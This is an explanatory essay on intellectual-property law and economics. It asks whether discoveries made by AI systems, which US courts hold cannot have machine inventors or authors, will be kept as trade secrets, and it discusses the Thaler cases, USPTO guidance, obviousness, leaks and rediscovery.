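# Will AI discoveries that cannot be patented or copyrighted be kept as trade secrets?

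## Patents, copyright, trade secrets and other ways to profit from a discovery

Patents and copyright give inventors and authors a temporary right to stop other people from using their work. In most countries, both laws assume that the inventor or author is human. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes machines that now make discoveries by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their beliefs, beginning with Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. US courts have refused to accept a machine as an inventor or author. An *AI-made discovery*, meaning one produced by an AI system without enough human contribution for any person to be its legal inventor or author, may therefore belong to nobody. An *AI-assisted discovery*, to which a person did contribute enough, can still qualify for a patent or copyright.

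A firm that cannot patent or copyright an AI-made discovery can still choose whom to tell about it. Since at least 2022, lawyers have predicted that many such firms will keep their discoveries secret. The public would then lose the technical descriptions now published in patents. How likely this is depends on how firms profit from knowledge, with and without legal protection.

### Why a discovery is hard to sell

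Any number of bakeries can use the same recipe at once, unlike an oven, and copying the recipe costs almost nothing. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that society therefore does best when everyone who could use a piece of information gets it free. But then nobody recovers the cost of finding it. Any arrangement that pays the discoverer through the market does so by keeping some users out.

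Without legal protection, the discoverer cannot simply sell copies, because the first customer can reproduce the information and undercut the seller. Arrow also doubted that any patent law could capture the full value of a finding. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who picks the metal for that reason is using the finding, and so is the researcher who hears of it and tries related metals. A law that charged all of them would be impossibly complex, so real patent laws cover much less. Basic research is the hardest to profit from, since its results are used only in more research.

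Buyers have a problem too, which economists call Arrow's disclosure paradox. They cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and then they have it and need not pay. If a firm offers a drug company a molecule that shrinks tumours, the drug company will want to see the structure before it names a price, and its chemists can make the molecule once they have seen it. A patent solves this because the seller can show the structure to everyone and still sue anyone who uses it. Where there is no patent, Arrow expected buyers to base their offers on what that sort of information is usually worth. A seller with an unusually good discovery would then get an ordinary price, which gives sellers a reason to keep their best discoveries off the market.

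### Patents

A US patent lets its owner exclude others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. Under 35 U.S.C. § 154, this right begins when the Patent Office grants the patent and ends 20 years after the filing date, so time under examination generally shortens the monopoly. The invention must be a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter (such as a chemical compound), and it must be new, useful and not obvious. A discovery outside those categories cannot be patented, however brilliant it is and whoever made it.

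In return for a patent, the inventor must make the invention public. 35 U.S.C. § 112 requires the applicant to describe it fully enough that a person skilled in the field could make and use it, and to include the best way of doing so that the inventor knows. Rivals may read this description as soon as it is published, learn from it and look for a different route to the same end. They may not make or use the invention itself until the patent expires, even if they thought of it independently. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) identifies this power to stop independent developers as the reason patents protect more widely than trade secrets do.

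### Copyright

Copyright lasts much longer than a patent but covers much less. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Long Does Copyright Protection Last?* gives the general term for recent works as the author's life plus 70 years. For a work made for hire, such as a program an employee writes on the job, the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. An author can get copyright without disclosing anything. But copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular words, code or images. 17 U.S.C. § 102(b) excludes every idea, process, system, principle and discovery, however it is described, and the Copyright Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* also excludes mathematical principles, formulas and algorithms.

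No discovery can be copyrighted, whether a person or an AI system makes it. The requirement of a human author removes copyright only from the text an AI system writes to describe its result and the code it writes to carry it out. This can matter a good deal for code, since a competitor who obtains an unprotected program may copy it line for line. But even if the program were copyrighted, the competitor could read a description of the method and write a new program. For inventions, the loss of patent protection matters more than the loss of copyright.

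### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable partly because others do not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means. The federal definition, in 18 U.S.C. § 1839, covers practically any business, scientific or technical information that meets these conditions, from formulas to customer data. The holder does not have to register or publish anything. Protection has no fixed term, so it can outlast any patent, but it ends permanently if the information becomes public.

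The definition of a trade secret does not require a human creator. Pelletier and a co-author (2022) based their case mainly on this point in IPWatchdog's *Protecting AI-Generated Inventions as Trade Secrets Requires Protecting the Generative AI as Well*. The statute defines an owner as the person or entity with rightful title, and they reasoned that a company owns what its AI system produces just as it owns the widgets its machines make. This is easy to accept when one company builds and runs the system, but when a drug company rents a model from an AI laboratory, their contract has to settle who owns the output.

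Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of confidence. It permits reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a product to the method behind it, and *rediscovery*, when a rival finds the same thing independently. The leading US case on how trade secret law and patent law fit together is *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw, a chemical company, began research in 1949 on crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Some of its employees left for a new competitor, Bicron, which was founded in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Harshaw sued, and the trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets the company claimed. The Supreme Court upheld that order. Harshaw would have had no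 claim if Bicron had worked out the methods independently.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, said that trade secret law protects inventions much less than patent law does, and thought it very unlikely that anyone with a clearly patentable invention would rely on secrecy instead. Justice Marshall agreed with the result, but thought that trade secret protection can be better than a patent for a firm that plans to use an invention itself rather than license it, because the protection has no time limit. Harshaw's conduct supports Marshall's view. Justice Douglas pointed out in his dissent that Harshaw's processes were patentable and that it had never sought a patent on them.

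Commentators already disagree about how well trade secret law protects discoveries made by AI. IPWatchdog's *AI and Trade Secrets* (2023) argues that nobody else should be able to get the same output from an AI system if the input stays secret, so a rival with the same result has probably stolen it. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which explicitly makes independent derivation lawful, and it assumes that two capable systems working on the same problem will not reach the same answer. Pelletier and a co-author more cautiously warned that if outsiders can copy the AI system, its inventions may count as readily ascertainable and never qualify as trade secrets.

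### Contracts, a head start and in-house use

Contracts can protect almost any discovery for as long as the parties agree, and the holder discloses it only to the other party. The usual forms are non-disclosure agreements, licences that limit use, and terms of service that forbid customers to reverse-engineer a product. Contracts bind only the people who sign them, so a stranger who learns the discovery honestly owes the holder nothing. But those who sign are bound even when the information is not property in any ordinary sense. Justice Holmes wrote of trade secrets in 1917 that "The property may be denied but the confidence cannot be," a passage Douglas quoted in *Kewanee*.

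Confidentiality agreements also ease Arrow's paradox, because they let a buyer examine a discovery without being free to use it. The *Kewanee* majority relied on this to argue that trade secret law spreads knowledge. Without that law, they wrote, holders would hoard their methods or build duplicate factories, because they could not trust a manufacturer with the details. But a drug company already researching the same target may well refuse to sign, for fear that it could not later prove it had developed its own molecule independently.

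A firm can profit from a discovery without any legal right to exclude others if it sells a product before rivals do. The length of this head start depends on how hard the product is to copy. It begins to run out at launch, when rivals learn that the problem can be solved.

*In-house use* means exploiting a discovery inside the firm that holds it instead of selling or licensing it. Arrow called this the only effective monopoly available to someone without legal protection, but he thought it wasteful for society and sometimes of little use to the holder. In his model, a new method lowers the cost of each unit from c to c′. If the saving is modest, an inventor who can charge royalties collects up to (c − c′) on every unit the whole industry sells. In a hypothetical industry that sells a million parts a year, a method that cuts the cost of a part from $10 to $8 could earn up to $2 million a year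 in royalties. A discoverer that cannot license the method and makes only 50,000 of the parts a year saves $100,000. To earn more, it needs *complementary assets*, which are the factories, data, computing power, distribution or approvals that turn a discovery into income. A large manufacturer already has them, so it loses much less than a small laboratory does when patents are unavailable.

### The prediction

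Pelletier and the co-author wrote in July 2022 that a shift to trade secrets was likely, because patent law excluded inventions with no human inventor and trade secret law did not. Supporters of patents for AI inventions were already warning that firms would hide their results and innovation would slow. Pelletier and the co-author thought this warning was overstated, partly because an invention in public use shows competitors that a solution exists, even if how it works is secret. That is a fair point about products sold publicly, but it doesn't apply to methods a firm uses only internally, which competitors don't see.

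Schneider (2023), in *The Coming Shift from Patent to Trade Secret Protection*, added that applying for a patent on a machine's invention gives the idea away, because the application makes it public and is then rejected. The *Kewanee* majority could assume that a failed applicant would still have a secret, because in 1974 the Patent Office kept failed applications confidential. It now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, although an applicant who files only in the United States can opt out. Schneider did not think the secrets would be safe either, because rivals' AI systems could lawfully work out how a product functions or find another way to the same result. The advantage would then go to whoever had an AI system whose solutions others could not reconstruct.

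A more guarded version of the argument appears in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Denying patents to AI discoveries may increase the amount of openly available science, or it may push well-funded firms to keep their discoveries secret. Discussions of secrecy tend to overlook the possibility that nobody will pay for the expensive testing an unprotected idea needs, so the idea is never developed.

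These arguments infer from legal rules what a sensible firm would do. They are plausible, but Harshaw kept its methods secret when it could have sought patents, and mathematicians publish theorems that nobody can patent. The link between missing patents and secrecy is evidently weaker than the prediction requires, and it varies with the kind of discovery.

### Three test cases

The human-inventor rule makes the least difference for theorems and algorithms. Copyright has never covered them, and a theorem as such cannot be patented, though an inventor can sometimes patent a machine or process that uses an algorithm.

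A drug molecule is close to the ideal subject for a patent. *AI and Trade Secrets* opens with an example in which a company asks an AI system to build a cancer cure on treatment methods that barely work, and gets one. Losing patent protection would hurt most for drugs, and secrecy is a poor substitute because regulators want to know what is in a medicine and any chemist can analyse a pill.

Customers see only the result of a training or production method, such as a cheaper way to train an AI model or grow a crystal. Firms therefore have reason to keep such methods secret whether or not they could patent them.

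The prediction combines several claims that could fail separately. The first is that protection is lost. This is uncertain because most research that uses AI still involves people, and the US Patent Office has been revising how it treats them. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) recounts that the office withdrew an earlier test that had borrowed the rules for joint human inventors. The second claim is that firms without protection will choose secrecy, when they could instead publish, rely on contracts, use the discovery in-house or drop it. The third concerns how secrecy would affect *follow-on innovation*, the later work by others that builds on a discovery, and the balance of power between the firms that hold such secrets and everyone else.

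## Which AI-made discoveries the law leaves unprotected

Nearly all the case law on whether machines can be inventors or authors comes from cases brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who builds AI systems. He has asked patent and copyright offices and courts in several countries to recognise his systems, and has lost in both the United States and Britain. The rulings are clear but narrow, because Thaler insisted that no human had contributed to the work. A firm that wants a patent has a strong incentive to tell the patent office that a human did contribute.

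### The Thaler cases

In July 2019 Thaler filed two US patent applications, for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container", and listed an AI system he calls DABUS as the only inventor. The Patent Office treated both as incomplete because they named no valid inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, agreed. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. The Supreme Court had already read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication here. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe the invention is theirs.

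Thaler also argued that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure rather than secrecy. The judges called this speculative and said it had no basis in the statute or the record. They expressly left open whether people can patent what they invent with the help of AI.

Thaler had filed in Britain in the autumn of 2018. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), five justices unanimously held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. They also rejected an argument that matters more to firms. Thaler said that he owned whatever DABUS devised because he owned DABUS, by analogy with the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The court replied that an invention is not tangible property, and that the Act's complete list of who may apply for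 a patent does not include the owner of a machine. Thaler's argument closely resembles the widget analogy that Pelletier and a co-author used for trade secrets. The British ruling concerns the right to a patent, so it does not refute them, but firms should not assume that they own an idea because they own the machine that produced it.

Both courts accepted Thaler's account. The US Patent Office did not challenge his statement that he had contributed nothing to the *conception* of the inventions, meaning the forming of a definite and complete idea of them in a human mind, and the British office did not question his account either.

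Thaler's copyright case concerned a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", whose sole author he listed as another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the D.C. Circuit inferred the meaning from the rest of the statute in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and so must be able to own property. The length of the term depends on when the author dies, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The judges did not think any one of these provisions was decisive, since married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning property. But they concluded that together the provisions make sense only if authors are human.

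Thaler's fallback argument was that he was the author because he employed the Creativity Machine. The judges answered that an employer can count as the author only if a human made the work. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal sets no precedent but leaves the ruling in place.

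### How much of an AI's output a person can copyright

The D.C. Circuit wrote that its human-author rule does not stop anyone from copyrighting work made with AI, provided the author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Thaler claimed to be that person, but too late for the judges to consider it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the rule will have little practical effect, because the user can be named as the author.

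The U.S. Copyright Office is much stricter about what a user has to do. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), it concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output, at least with the technology generally available at the time. One of its examples was a picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists the details the prompt left open and the system filled in: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and an out-of-place human hand. The office was not persuaded that repeatedly revising the prompt changes this.

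A person can still copyright their own writing or drawing that remains visible in AI output, their creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and their creative changes to it. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office registered the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images, which came from the image generator Midjourney. By January 2025 the office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material on similar terms. It also said nobody had made the case for Congress to create a new right for AI output.

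Someone registering a copyright for a work that contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material should disclose that material and describe the human contribution. An important difference is that patent applicants face no similar rule.

### Countries that differ

Under section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and protection lasts 50 years. A program that an AI system wrote by itself may therefore be protected by copyright in Britain but not in the United States. The British protection is uncertain because the Act also requires a work to be original, which courts usually judge by the author's own creative choices, and because the government proposed in a December 2024 consultation to drop the rule unless respondents showed that it was beneficial.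 The rule also covers only the text of a program, not the method behind it.

South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor in 2021. Its patent office checks an application's formalities but not whether the invention deserves a patent, so the grant is weak evidence that South African judges would accept a machine inventor. Applicants normally file in one country and then claim that filing date elsewhere, but the US Patent Office refuses such a claim if the foreign application names an AI tool as the sole inventor, as Thaler's did. Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that if a foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the US application can name only the person.

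A German precedent is more useful to firms. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice held that only a human can be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

### Conception by one person

The Thaler cases cover applicants who admit that no human made the invention. Other applicants in the United States need to know how much a person must contribute, and the Patent Office has given two different answers in less than two years.

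The first guidance came in February 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the patent office borrowed the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. A joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, and the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention. It must also go beyond explaining what the field already knows. The office applied this test to a person working with an AI system, much as if the system were a colleague, so the person could qualify as an inventor by contributing a significant part.

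The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published in November, withdrew all of this. The office reasoned that *Pannu* determines which of several people are joint inventors, so it does not apply when one person works with a machine. That person must meet the ordinary test for any inventor, which is conception. They must have had a specific solution in mind, covering every element that the patent claims, and clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could build it without extensive research or experiment. If several people worked on the invention, *Pannu* still applies among them.

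The new approach is better for applicants in some ways. The office now classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and databases, and accepts that they may "generate ideas" without becoming inventors. But a person working alone must now have conceived the whole invention, whereas a significant share used to be enough.

It isn't obvious how those two positions fit together. If a chemist asks an AI for a molecule and reads its structure off the screen, she has a definite and complete idea, but it is unclear whether she formed it or received it. The office cites old cases in which people, including Samuel Morse, took ideas from books and experts and were still the inventors. Morse, however, put those ideas together himself. If a human colleague had handed the chemist the finished structure, the colleague would be the inventor. A lenient judge could say that a tool has no such claim, so the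 first person to grasp the invention conceived it, while a strict judge could say that nobody did. The Federal Circuit left this question open in 2022, and the guidance does not resolve it.

### Naming a person as the inventor

The person who set the problem has the weakest claim to be the inventor. The guidance, following a 1994 Federal Circuit decision, requires a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". Asking an AI system to find a drug that shrinks a certain tumour only sets a general goal.

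Prompts can be much more specific than that, and lawyers are already advising clients to make them so. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two examples from the US law firm Nixon Peabody. A researcher who gives the system genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions can say that the system merely carried out instructions. A researcher who asks for any possible treatment in all available cancer data cannot say this, and would need to show creative screening or testing afterwards. The first researcher's argument could still fail, because the patent would claim the gene, and the researcher specified how to search but may have had no idea which gene would turn up.

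A scientist who designs tests for 5,000 molecules proposed by an AI system, sees that one of them works and understands why may not qualify as its inventor, though in many laboratories this is most of the work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, the 1994 case behind the guidance, scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT, and government scientists ran tests that showed it was active against the virus. For most of the patents in dispute, the court held that the company's scientists had conceived the invention before the tests, and that the testers were not joint inventors. The position of a scientist who tests a machine's suggestions seems similar to that of those testers. The rule for plant patents is stricter. The patent office reminds applicants that a person who notices that a plant is unique and reproduces it, without helping to create it, cannot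 patent it, and says that this also applies to plants bred with AI.

A firm is more likely to get a patent if a person improves on the AI's output. If a chemist sees why an AI-designed molecule breaks down too quickly in the liver and works out a change that fixes it, she has conceived the altered molecule. A patent on the altered version does not cover the original, which rivals may use if they learn of it and it works well enough. The firm therefore has reason to patent the improved version and disclose as little as possible about the original.

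Naming a human inventor works well when that person did something specific, and the contribution required is modest by the standards of ordinary research. Naming one gets harder as AI systems become more independent. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes AI agents already working in drug discovery, chip design and materials research. If an agent chooses the target, runs the search and interprets the tests, a firm may have nobody it can honestly name.

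### Who checks, and what happens if the claim fails

The Patent Office rarely checks whether an AI made the invention described in an application. It presumes that the people named are the true inventors, and its guidance tells examiners to reject applications that list an AI system as an inventor. An applicant who leaves the AI off the form and signs the oath will usually face no further questions. Knowingly signing a false oath is a serious matter, but the office has no routine way to detect it.

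The check on whether a human made the invention comes years later, from a competitor whom the patent holder has sued. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* advises accused infringers to consider improper inventorship as a defence and to seek records of how the inventors used AI. Prompts and outputs are unusually good evidence because an AI system may have kept a time-stamped transcript, whereas lawyers in ordinary inventorship disputes argue over memories and old notebooks. The transcript can also save a patent if it shows that the human had the idea first, so Nixon Peabody tells patent holders to ask inventors about AI use and keep the specific prompts. The firm also warns that putting an invention into a public AI tool can endanger its status as a trade secret, and suggests secrecy as an option where no clear human inventor exists.

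The guidance will not help a patent holder much in court, because it does not bind judges, who may read the law on conception more strictly than examiners do. If no human conceived what a claim covers, the claim is invalid. Whether the rest of the patent would survive is less certain, and a ruling of 2 April 2026, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, has made lawyers nervous about it. Fortress had left a coinventor, Huang, off its patent applications. US law allows such mistakes to be corrected only if every party concerned gets notice and a chance to be heard, and Fortress could not find Huang. The court held that Huang was a party concerned, so the error could not be corrected and two patents were invalid (Schmitz, 2026).

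Nixon Peabody's lawyers read the case as a warning that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* goes further, arguing that if an AI system really were a joint inventor, leaving it off would be an error like Fortress's that nobody could ever correct, because *Thaler v. Vidal* forbids naming it. That conclusion follows only if an AI system can be a joint inventor. The Patent Office rejects that premise, reasoning that an AI system is a tool and can no more be a missing inventor than a microscope can. Courts have good reason to agree, since *Thaler v. Vidal* holds that only humans can be inventors.

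A more ordinary danger is a poor record. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) warns that the files may not show which of several people conceived the invention, or whether anyone else did, so the owner will not know whom to notify. But the article also cautions against panic. Fortress had conceded that Huang was a coinventor, while an owner who disputes a claim of coinventorship benefits from the presumption that an issued patent is valid, which the challenger must overcome with clear and convincing evidence.

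Lawyers disagree about how much this should worry firms. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, wants buyers and investors to treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk and to mark down the value of AI-assisted patents. Akopyan (2026), in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, thinks most warnings blame AI for damage that people do by using the wrong channels and by bad judgment. Both can be right, because the risk varies between patents. Most patents never reach a courtroom, and for those, naming a human inventor is enough. But generic manufacturers routinely challenge the patents on successful drugs, and they will pay for a thorough search of the logs. The human-inventor rule is therefore most likely to threaten the most valuable patents.

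### Obviousness when everyone has AI

Even with a human inventor, a discovery can't be patented under 35 U.S.C. § 103 if it would have been obvious, when the application was filed, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This hypothetical person knows the existing literature and has the usual abilities and tools. In chemistry, for example, if those tools include a capable AI system, such a person can find much more than a chemist could in 2015, so more discoveries may count as obvious.

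Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who argued Thaler's US appeals, has long held that once inventive machines are standard in a field, patent law should judge obviousness from the viewpoint of a skilled person who has one. Taken to its logical conclusion, this standard would make almost everything obvious. A chemist might work out a molecule without a machine and still lose the patent, because an ordinary competitor would have got the same answer by asking one.

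Under § 103, the way an invention was made does not count against its patentability. Thaler argued that this must cover invention by machine. The Federal Circuit replied that the provision concerns obviousness, not who can be an inventor. It means that an invention found by routine testing, without any flash of genius, can still deserve a patent. Whether an AI-assisted discovery is obvious therefore depends on how easily a person of ordinary skill would have found it, not on how easily the firm did.

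The threat to patentability is probably greatest where the answer can be found by trying the options. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court said that when a problem has a limited number of identified and predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try them, and the one that works is likely to be obvious. Someone working by hand might reasonably try ten options, but an AI system and an automated laboratory may make it practical to try ten thousand.

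There are limits to how far AI can make inventions obvious. Courts judge obviousness as of the filing date, so a better model released in 2028 cannot invalidate a patent filed in 2026. To show that an AI system would have found the invention, a challenger will also need a system that was not trained on the patent, and most later models will have been. For a drug to be obvious, a skilled person must have had a reasonable expectation of success, and molecules that look good in simulation very often fail in animals.

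Obviousness also depends on the tools people in the field ordinarily have. A laboratory's unreleased model is not an ordinary tool, so its results may be far from obvious to everyone else. But the model may have done so much of the work that nobody at the laboratory conceived the result. At a firm using a weaker, widely available model, the scientists had to do more of the thinking, but rivals could have done the same with the same tool, so the result may be obvious. Patents are safest where a person supplied an idea that the common models would not have produced.

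### The test cases

The table applies these rules to the three test cases and to AI-written source code, under US law. The last column is for cases in which an AI system produced the main result and a person did the rest.

| Output | Never protectable, whoever made it | Protectable only if a person conceived or wrote it | What a person's added work can still protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem or algorithm | The theorem or algorithm itself | A machine or process that applies it (patent); the wording of the proof (copyright) | A human-conceived application; passages a person wrote |
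| Drug molecule | The goal of treating the disease | The molecule, its medical use, its formulation and the way to make it (patent) | A human-conceived variant, dose or formulation, but not the original molecule |
| Training or production method | Abstract mathematical steps | The process (patent); the software that runs it (copyright) | A human-conceived improvement to the process |
| Source code | The method the code carries out, as far as copyright goes | The text of the code (copyright); a qualifying process that it performs (patent) | Passages a person wrote or creatively changed; a creative arrangement of the whole |

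A missing human inventor costs the holder of a theorem almost nothing, so it cannot explain why a firm would keep one secret.

A production method could be denied a patent because AI devised it, but a patent on a way of growing crystals, for example, is hard to enforce anyway, because the infringement happens inside competitors' factories, where it is hard to detect. The loss matters even less for a method of training AI models, since an examiner may object that it is only mathematics even if a human devised it.

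An engineer who asks an AI for a program and uses the result unchanged probably owns no copyright in it, under the Copyright Office's view of prompts. If she rewrites parts of it, or builds it creatively into a larger system, she has copyright in her own contribution. Large programs will often be a mixture, and their owners may not know which lines are protected. That makes it harder to sue someone who copies the code, and gives the owners a reason to keep it secret.

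If no person conceived the drug molecule, the firm can patent only what its people added, such as a slow-release tablet. A rival can sell the same molecule in an ordinary tablet once regulators allow generic copies. Regulators delay generics for some years, regardless of who or what invented the drug.

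## How long a discovery stays secret and what the secret is worth

A firm that doubts it could defend a patent on an AI-made discovery has to estimate how long it could keep the discovery secret. Economists describe this with the *rate of loss*, λ (lambda), the yearly rate at which secrets of a given kind end. If λ is 0.1, roughly one in ten ends each year and the average secret lasts ten years. A secret can end because someone works it out from the product, because it leaks, or because a rival finds the same thing independently. λ is the sum of the rates for these three causes, so a firm that stops every leak may still lose its secret within months if rivals are close to finding it themselves.

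### Reverse engineering

AI has made software much easier to reverse engineer. When programmers fix a security flaw in a public program, the fix contains clues to the flaw, and attackers study it to try to exploit the flaw before users update. This used to take hours of expert reading, which gave users some time, but attackers now give up almost nothing by trying, according to PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers. Software is an unusually easy case because a computer can check each guess immediately, whereas someone trying to work out how a competitor grows a crystal has to test each guess in a furnace.

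Firms have meanwhile been giving customers less to reverse-engineer, as the law professor Jeanne Fromer argued in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (2019). A company that runs its software on its own servers shows customers only the results. If the software learned its rules from data, an outsider can't easily infer them from a few outputs. And as machines take over the work, fewer people need to know how it is done, so fewer can take the secret to a competitor. Fromer concluded that firms could now avoid the usual ways secrets get out, that trade secret protection had therefore become too strong, and that lawmakers should cut it back.

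Her argument applies to a method that stays on a firm's own computers, but not to a discovery the firm has to ship, such as a drug.

It is also unclear how far a rival may go in using AI to uncover someone else's secret. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, notes that a court might treat such use as "improper means", which would make the people who control the AI liable. Using AI to analyse a product bought in a shop should be lawful, since people have always been free to do this by hand. It is harder to say whether using AI to piece together a competitor's plans from thousands of scattered traces would count as improper means.

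### Leaks

People change jobs and take what they know with them, as Harshaw's employees did, and a court order can only partly prevent this. If an AI system finds a method and other machines carry it out, perhaps only a handful of people will ever understand it, so fewer could take it to another employer. If each person who knows a secret had a 0.5% chance of letting it out in any year, twenty people would add about 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing it, and four would add about 2.

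However, a secret stored in a computer file can leak in full within seconds. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Software firms often ship a compressed version of their code that computers can run but people can hardly read. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) counts 512,000 lines in 1,906 files, including 44 finished features that Anthropic had not yet released and the logic that directs the underlying model. An intern at another company posted about the leak before dawn, and within hours more than 8,100 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, contained copies. An earlier version had leaked in much the same way in February 2025.

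Trade secret law gave Anthropic little help. The company could hardly claim it had taken reasonable steps to protect the code, since it had put the file on a public registry itself, for the second time in about a year. The developers who downloaded it had not stolen anything, because they used the same channel as every customer. Sprankling cites a California appeals court that thought an internet posting need not end a secret if it is obscure or short-lived enough. But thousands of copies of Anthropic's code had been made, so it would no longer be secret even if a judge excused the accident.

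Anthropic fell back on copyright. US law lets a copyright owner demand that a website take down infringing copies, and GitHub complied. The notices also took down thousands of repositories that held no leaked code, including some of Anthropic's own, and the company withdrew the excess takedowns. Another hosting service, Gitlawb, refused to remove anything. The larger problem was that Anthropic's chief executive had implied that Claude helped write Claude Code, so parts of it may have no copyright under *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Innovation Attorney argues that Anthropic still owns what its developers contributed creatively, but that identifying those contributions would require a piece-by-piece review of the program. GitHub acted on the notices without such a review. Some developers also wrote new programs that did the same things, which copyright does not prevent.

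The leak exposed the software around Anthropic's model but not the model itself. Anthropic could also still seek patents on any method in the code that a person had conceived, because US law gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure. But a firm that relies on both secrecy and copyright to protect code written by an AI system may end up with neither, because a single mistake can end the secrecy and the copyright may never have existed.

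Discoveries can also leak through AI chatbots, because people type unpublished work into systems that other companies run. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in *Science*, describes the worry that, besides a model memorising somebody's draft, a provider could analyse conversations in bulk to see which problems attract attention and which seem close to a solution. In a small field, a few people who keep asking about an unusual problem would stand out. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but some scientists already take precautions. Zhang Jiaxin's *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a biologist in Münster who uses AI only to check her code for errors, and replaces the variable names with generic labels first.

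### Rediscovery

The best-documented recent case of rivals closing in on the same discovery comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They made their breakthrough on 15 August 2026. By 22 August they had checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies proofs. They kept it private while they tried to write a readable version.

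OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the Clay Institute's problems had been solved. OpenAI then set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. The group that solved Navier–Stokes used about 10,000 AI agents at a time and had a proof 88 hours after the effort began. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed to release their own results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours later.

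The two teams proved different theorems. Buckmaster and Alpöge showed that blowup can happen in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI showed it for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, and for Euler with no force at all. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published, and that both seem to have overcome its remaining obstacle, making the outside force smooth. This was therefore not a clean case of independent discovery, but it does show that a rival with a stronger model could catch up with a year's private work, and in one respect overtake it, within a week.

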